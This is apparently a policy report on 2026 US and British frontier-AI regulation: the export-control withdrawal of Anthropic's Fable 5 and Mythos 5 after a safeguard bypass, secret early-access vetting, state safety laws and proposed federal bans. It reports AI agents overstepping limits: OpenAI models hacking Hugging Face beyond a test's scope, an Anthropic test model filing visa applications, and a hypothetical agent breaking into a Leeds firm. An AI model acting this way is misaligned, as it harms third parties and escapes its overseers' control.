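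Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. What happened next is disputed. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, which is that a tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws.

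At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases.

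The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China (HSF Kramer, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

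According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

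The government still had reason to worry about the bypass. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from using the hacking ability that Anthropic restricted in Mythos, so a technique that produced harmless results in June might have led to a more dangerous one in July. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had unblocked only requests within that margin. Anthropic's account is far more specific than the government's, but it comes from the company with the most to lose.

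The models came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it returned first because officials knew who would be using it.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts but also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He thereby dropped the requirement but not the department's claim that it could impose one. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next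 day.

When Anthropic announced the restoration, it promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside the government's testers. It also promised to warn the government quickly of serious bypasses and to provide a share of its computing power for government research. Some of these commitments built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the directive did not produce all of them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

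### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all customers on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but released it to a small group of partners instead. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it had told officials about the partners' participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" in a public post. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

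The request came two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product in an evening. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, under which companies at least knew in advance what they had to do.

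Officials then took a wider role in deciding who got early access. Executive Order 14409 had told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. This became a programme called Gold Eagle. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was using Gold Eagle to dictate which organisations could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that Anthropic had until then chosen the Glasswing partners itself, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Both lists now needed government approval. The White House told reporters that participation was voluntary. De Mooy wrote that by early August roughly 100 organisations had access and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

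### Is this licensing in practice?

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials set the standard a model must meet, choose its first users and decide when everyone else may have it. Companies cooperate because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to one president holding this power in secret, without a statute or a court to check it. Officials could, for example, give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other.

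Four days before the directive, Heath expected officials to gain control with the companies' help. He reasoned that large developers would benefit from a system in which they and the government decided who counted as a trusted partner, and that smaller competitors would struggle to get in. He also thought courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that no statute supported.

Events in June confirmed only part of this. Trusted partners did become the main instrument of control, but the government also used compulsion, under an export statute that the executive order never mentions.

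The White House says that it runs a partnership and that nobody needs its permission. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the disclaimer about licensing and contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

Conner calls the directive a stark contradiction of that disclaimer. It was a political contradiction, but the two can both stand legally, because the disclaimer says only that section 3 of the order does not authorise licensing. Another section preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and Lutnick relied on one of those laws. The disclaimer therefore gives developers no assurance against licensing under other laws.

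The best evidence about early access comes from the government's own records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, but it had to list them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), 28 of the records are messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to it.

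This fits CNBC's account. Developers propose customers and officials approve them, and the practice continued for months after the June crisis. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of how early access works, whatever its legal form.

There is less evidence on general release. Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two models for 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval to launch a third. Both cases predate the finished framework, dated 31 July. The list of records does not show whether officials have since approved public launches, or what they would do if a developer went ahead without approval.

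CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House still had not published the seven-page framework, and it remained secret in November. The Office of the National Cyber Director has refused to release it, citing national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice. The office also withheld the only record it identified as covering the framework's legal authority, a 24 May draft of the executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

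Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and would show attackers what the government cannot detect. De Mooy argues that export law has long handled this problem by publishing the threshold and classifying the method. Companies that sold encryption software could look up the key length at which controls began. The same approach would let developers know whether the framework covered their models without showing them the tests.

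Secrecy also favours companies that already deal with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, and that groups on the left and right want it published. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has read it, and whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

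An ordinary licensing law would give a developer criteria, a deadline, a written decision and a right of appeal. US officials have much of a licensing authority's power over early access, but none of these protections is publicly set out. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

### What a company could challenge in court

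A company can more easily challenge an export-control directive in court than a request, because a directive imposes a legal duty. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down Lutnick's letter. Anthropic negotiated instead. The government withdrew the letter a week later and could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide, although courts sometimes continue with a case if the government could easily repeat what it did.

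Legion's main claim is that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. That claim depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of Anthropic's Mythos 5 would probably qualify, but customers who query the model never see the weights.

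Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's theory hard to reconcile with its own rules. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology alone was not a release. Its regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rule on object code suggests that such a difficult extraction is not enough.

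Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter's second ground concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

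The department has a better argument if it focuses on the model's output. Export law's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers output that helps someone build a cyber weapon. Before the letter became public, he called the legal basis plausible but doubted that a concern about some outputs could justify a ban on all foreign use, unless the safeguards were failing. The letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June weakens this argument because it named the models themselves rather than any category of output.

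A plaintiff also cannot rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from it. The plaintiff therefore has to show that officials acted outside their powers altogether or violated the Constitution, not just that the department reasoned badly or ignored evidence. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

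One constitutional claim is that the department denied Anthropic due process. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company the president had ordered to sell its wind farms was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even in a national security case. Anthropic got about an hour and a half's notice, in a letter without details. It would still have to persuade a court that its interest in selling access to a model deserves the same protection as a company's ownership of wind farms.

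The First Amendment raises a harder question because American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, meaning rules that require official permission before someone may speak or publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court held that the export licensing scheme for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. Developers can still cite the opinion's reasoning, but it is not binding precedent.

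Unlike source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt access to a judge, and a burden of proof on the censor. No public information suggests that the current framework has any of these protections.

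Users may have a better claim than developers, since people use models to write and to obtain information. Legion made a version of this argument, citing a statutory exemption for "informational materials". But that exemption is in economic sanctions law, and the Export Control Reform Act has no identical provision. The government would also reply that it was restricting a tool's ability to break into computers, not anyone's opinions.

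That reply would be less convincing if officials had punished a company for its views or demanded changes to what a model says about politics. Anthropic could point out that the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" in February after a contract dispute, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to other companies' models with similar abilities. Unequal treatment does not prove retaliation, especially since Amazon's report concerned only Fable, but it would help a plaintiff obtain internal documents.

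The voluntary framework is much harder to challenge in court. A developer that delays a launch at the government's request has agreed to the delay, so there is no order for a judge to set aside. Executive Order 14409 also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. An organisation left off the list of trusted partners may lose business, but to challenge its exclusion it would have to identify a legal right to early access. Without knowing the criteria, it also cannot show that officials misapplied them.

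## What do American states and Congress add?

The only US statutes written specifically for the safety of frontier models are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted them, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but its members have drafted bills with measures ranging from regular audits to a ban on the most capable systems. Two of these drafts would override state laws.

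### From release bans to disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, described in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

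In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also barred releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with legislators. The amendment followed in January 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, on the New York State Senate's website, repeats most of California's definitions word for word. It contains no ban on releases, and neither state's law lets officials stop a launch.

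Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure Biden had used. The count includes later refinement, so a developer that builds on an existing model cannot count only the new work. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue therefore avoids most of these duties.

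The table compares the New York text with the Californian one, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
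| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws require a large developer to publish a framework covering how it looks for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights. The developer must review the framework every year and justify any important change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses.

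Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so officials see only what the company chose to assess.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A company with weak precautions can comply by describing them honestly. The law's force comes from making it illegal for a large developer to depart from its own framework or make misleading statements about it. This also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. New York has tried to limit such vagueness by asking for a description "in detail", and its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

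*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends the general approach. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to show their evidence and then checks it. The checking is weaker so far, because neither statute gives officials a right to test a model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

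Employees can report some of what officials cannot see. Under SB 53, developers may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Engineers outside the safety teams have only California's general whistleblower law, and the RAISE Act has no comparable whistleblower section.

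New York adds a form of registration. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its main owners and contacts, and paying a share of the new office's costs. The Act gives the office no power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, so registration is not a licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Even the $1 million fine for more serious breaches is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large. Neither law sets a comparable fine for smaller frontier developers.

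### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of how well they could hack. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

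*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can therefore break into another company without triggering a report. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both Californian bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one was a mistake.

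New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its definition is the same as California's. The Medicare breach in Australia shows how little a deadline matters by itself. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording that breach to tell the Australian agency, well beyond both states' deadlines. But nobody was hurt, so probably neither deadline would have applied, and any report would have gone to officials in California or New York.

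California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pursued the Hugging Face case anyway. His office opened a formal investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), and he served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

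An attorney general can bring such a case without a reportable incident. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, and California has a general law against unfair business practices. Either could cover conduct that the reporting rule does not. Bonta would still have to prove what OpenAI promised and how it fell short, which is harder than proving that it missed a deadline.

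### The fight over pre-emption

In 2025 Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

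Trump then turned to an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

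An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so without a new statute the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already overrides the state's rules. It could argue that California burdens commerce between states, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it upheld a Californian law on pork that mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The argument that SB 53 compels speech is more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. It should help California defend SB 53 that the results of safety tests are more factual than opinions about hate speech. Neither argument had overturned the law by November 2026, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published advice on how to implement it.

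Congress could settle the matter by statute. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that on 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft, which it calls the Great American AI Act, would require twice-yearly audits of the leading companies, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

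Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bargain by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm it can foresee. Neither draft had become law by early December, and any bill this Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one convenes on 3 January.

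Democracy is a good argument for a national rule, because developers sell the same model in every state and the strictest large state in effect sets terms for people who cannot vote there. Federal agencies also hold the classified knowledge needed to test a model for some of the most dangerous abilities. The usual argument, that state laws form a patchwork, is weaker for now because New York copied most of California's text, few companies earn $500 million a year, and both states can let developers meet their incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule. It will get stronger if other states write their own definitions.

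Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because it might then fail to act, citing its gridlock on data protection and AI (The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will also grow 2⁶ = 64 times in the three years that the states wait. State laws produce evidence that federal legislators could use, including evidence of mistakes such as California's narrow definition of an incident.

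The effect of overriding state laws depends on what replaces them. Congress could set a minimum standard and let states go further, which would address Bonta's concern but not the companies'. If Congress insists on a single national rule, the Senate draft offers far more in return than the 2025 moratorium did, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no power to block a model. A moratorium with no federal duties would remove the country's only frontier safety statutes.

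### The proposed bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill came amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced development. The bill would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

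*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines the banned technology in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, from other systems.

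The first definition is the bill's main weakness. Current models match people at a wide range of tasks, and *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, argues that the ban would cover existing products. The sponsors could reply that no current model matches the full breadth of human performance. But because violations could lead to prison, developers would need to know where the line falls before they start training. The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but no evaluator can safely test whether a system can overthrow a government.

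Some people who build these systems support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have asked for more government oversight, which is much less than a ban, but Trump has resisted even added oversight. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

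Casar also wants a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help create more capable successors with less and less human involvement. According to the same Reason article, he has called this ban a priority for the next Congress. It would not depend on whether a model is as clever as a person, and it would apply inside the laboratory, before any release.

A ban on using AI to build better models would need its own threshold for how much AI involvement to allow. If it covered any AI contribution, it would immediately outlaw work that is already routine at Anthropic and OpenAI. If it covered only research with no human involvement, a company could avoid it by keeping a few people in the process. A workable rule would probably have to limit how much of the work AI may do without human review, and inspectors would need the company's internal records to check compliance.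 The quarterly summaries under SB 53 are a start, but they cover risk assessments, not whether people or AI did the research.

Either ban would have to pass both chambers and get Trump's signature, or win two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. His term lasts until January 2029. States can act sooner unless Congress stops them. Bonta and a California state senator have already proposed a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits" (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

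## Where do the two systems really differ?

The US regulates frontier models more heavily than Britain does, although a common summary is that Britain regulates AI and America does not. Three American states have passed frontier laws, and the federal government has forced a company to withdraw two models. Britain has no statute on frontier models and has never stopped a release.

Some standard comparisons of the two countries were more reasonable when they were published. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British policy, described Britain as less cautious than the EU but "more willing to address risks than the US" in July 2025, eleven months before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. That description still holds in one respect, since AISI studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, whereas Executive Order 14409 defines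 the models it covers by their hacking ability alone.

### One hypothetical model in two countries

Halyard, a fictional company, has its headquarters in San Francisco, a small office in London and annual revenue of $2 billion. It is about to train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The model will turn out to be very good at hacking, and Halyard wants to sell it in both countries.

Halyard needs only its own management's approval to start training. Trump revoked the federal reporting rule in 2025, and California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework but gives officials no authority over the training run. Britain requires nothing of Halyard, and would have no frontier AI rules to apply even if the data centre were in Wales.

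Halyard might choose to follow the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The president and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of checks: controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, even for the companies that signed it.

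The next stage is **internal use**, when Halyard's engineers start writing code with the model. Under SB 53, the company must send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. British officials receive nothing, even about use in the London office.

The Commerce Department, however, could claim authority over that office. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from a British defence think tank, quotes the directive to Anthropic as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including employees. A British engineer in London could lose access to her own employer's model on an American official's orders, and no British official has an equivalent power.

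AISI then asks to **test** Halyard's model, and Halyard can legally refuse. Most large developers agree, but not always before release. Google DeepMind, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without first giving AISI access.

The US government can also obstruct Britain's testing of new models. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, but had since dropped the request. If the report is right, a request with no known legal force endangered Britain's main safeguard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective but say its way of working, which depends on early access, "has been under threat".

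In the United States, Halyard can make an agreement with CAISI. *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), which the law firm K&L Gates published a week before Trump signed the June order, says these agreements provide for unclassified tests on cyber security, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Halyard can also submit the model to the NSA's classified test under the order's voluntary framework.

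Halyard can legally refuse both, but if it wants to accept, it may not know how. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that companies were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review their models, and which models the framework covered. One person quoted said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a frontier model.

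No law in either country requires permission to release the model. The nearest British limit is in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A prosecutor would struggle to apply this to a model with thousands of lawful uses and working safeguards. In California, Halyard must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

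After what happened to Anthropic, Halyard's lawyers would probably still advise it to wait for word from Washington. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6, although the company said government control over access should not become the "long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. British customers would have to wait as well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the first users of GPT-5.6 as a small set of US companies. If officials treated Halyard the same way, a British bank that wanted the model to find security flaws in its own software would get it after its American competitors.

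Suppose that during a test, one of Halyard's agents breaks into the server of a small engineering firm in Leeds and copies its files. Nobody is hurt and the damage comes to £200,000, so SB 53 does not require Halyard to report the incident.

Federal officials would expect Halyard to report the incident. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, a White House task force declared that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement did not explain how officials would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply. It also named no statute. Halyard would probably report anyway, because the director of national intelligence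 leads the task force (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), and few companies would want to antagonize that official.

In Britain, the Leeds firm must tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours if the stolen files contain personal data and the theft puts people at risk. But Halyard has no duty to tell any British authority how its model behaved. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could change that, but probably only for models that essential services rely on.

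Finally, both governments want Halyard's model **withdrawn**. The US Commerce Secretary can send a letter like the one in June, and Halyard would have to comply before challenging it. British ministers have no comparable power. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and Ofcom can ask a court to block some online services, but neither power covers a model's hacking ability.

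In an extreme case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament. Such regulations lapse after 30 days, and ministers made none even during the Covid pandemic. The prime minister would more likely telephone Halyard, and then perhaps the White House.

Halyard could put its model outside both governments' control by publishing the weights. Britain does not restrict this. American export rules generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, so the Commerce Department would have to send Halyard a letter before publication, and no court has decided whether such a letter could stop it from publishing. California's disclosure duties apply whether or not Halyard publishes the weights.

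The Leeds firm could sue for its losses, but it would face similar problems in both countries. It would have to prove that Halyard owed it a duty of care and breached it, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. British law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but not for damage to business property, and it is doubtful whether software supplied online counts as a product. The American computer crime statute allows some victims of hacking to sue, but not for negligent software design. Any fine under SB 53 would go to the state.

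Criminal law is no easier to apply. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But in both countries the main hacking offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and Halyard's engineers did not intend the break-in.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | No frontier statute; cyber security Bill pending | State statutes; federal action under export law or by request |
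| Access for testers | AISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI and the NSA, if the developer agrees, with export controls as a possible threat |
| Power to stop | None designed for models | Commerce Secretary's letter, legally disputed |
| Incident reporting | No duty specific to AI models | State duty for the gravest incidents; White House demand with no stated penalty |
| Openness to the public | AISI publishes selected results | Developers publish frameworks under state law; the federal framework is secret |
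| Open-weight release | Unrestricted | State disclosure duties; export controls weak after publication |
| Liability | Mainly negligence, with little case law on AI | Mainly state negligence and product law, plus state fines |

### Why the systems differ

The most obvious explanation is jurisdiction. Most frontier developers are American companies, which, according to Ritchie and colleagues, gives the US government a direct influence over the industry that Britain lacks. Britain also lacks the EU's power to shape markets. A British order against Halyard would at most take the model away from British customers, whereas the June letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

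Britain has few rules at home, and jurisdiction does not explain why. Parliament could place duties on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, without waiting for anyone else. The EU has even less of the industry's leading talent than Britain does, yet it regulates American developers that sell there. Jurisdiction did not make Washington act either, since the federal government had the same authority over the same companies in 2025 and used very little of it.

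The two governments also have different legal tools, which explain more of the difference. American officials already had a broadly worded export statute, and Lutnick used it three days after Fable 5 went on sale. British ministers usually need a new Act before they can compel a company to do something. Their October clause on AI was still not law at the start of December. AISI can discover in an afternoon that a model is dangerous, but no minister has the power to order the company to stop.

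The choice of export law also affected who the US restrictions covered. Officials were worried about a way round Fable's safeguards, which American criminals could use as easily as foreign ones. Export law is concerned with foreigners, so the letter barred every British hospital from using the models but didn't bar American criminals, who kept access until Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

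Still, the statute alone does not explain the decision to use it, because Biden's officials had the same statute and never used it to withdraw a released model. The difference in 2026 was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. K&L Gates reported in May that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had publicly compared the planned review of new models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Trump's June order made the review voluntary, but within two weeks Anthropic needed a licence.

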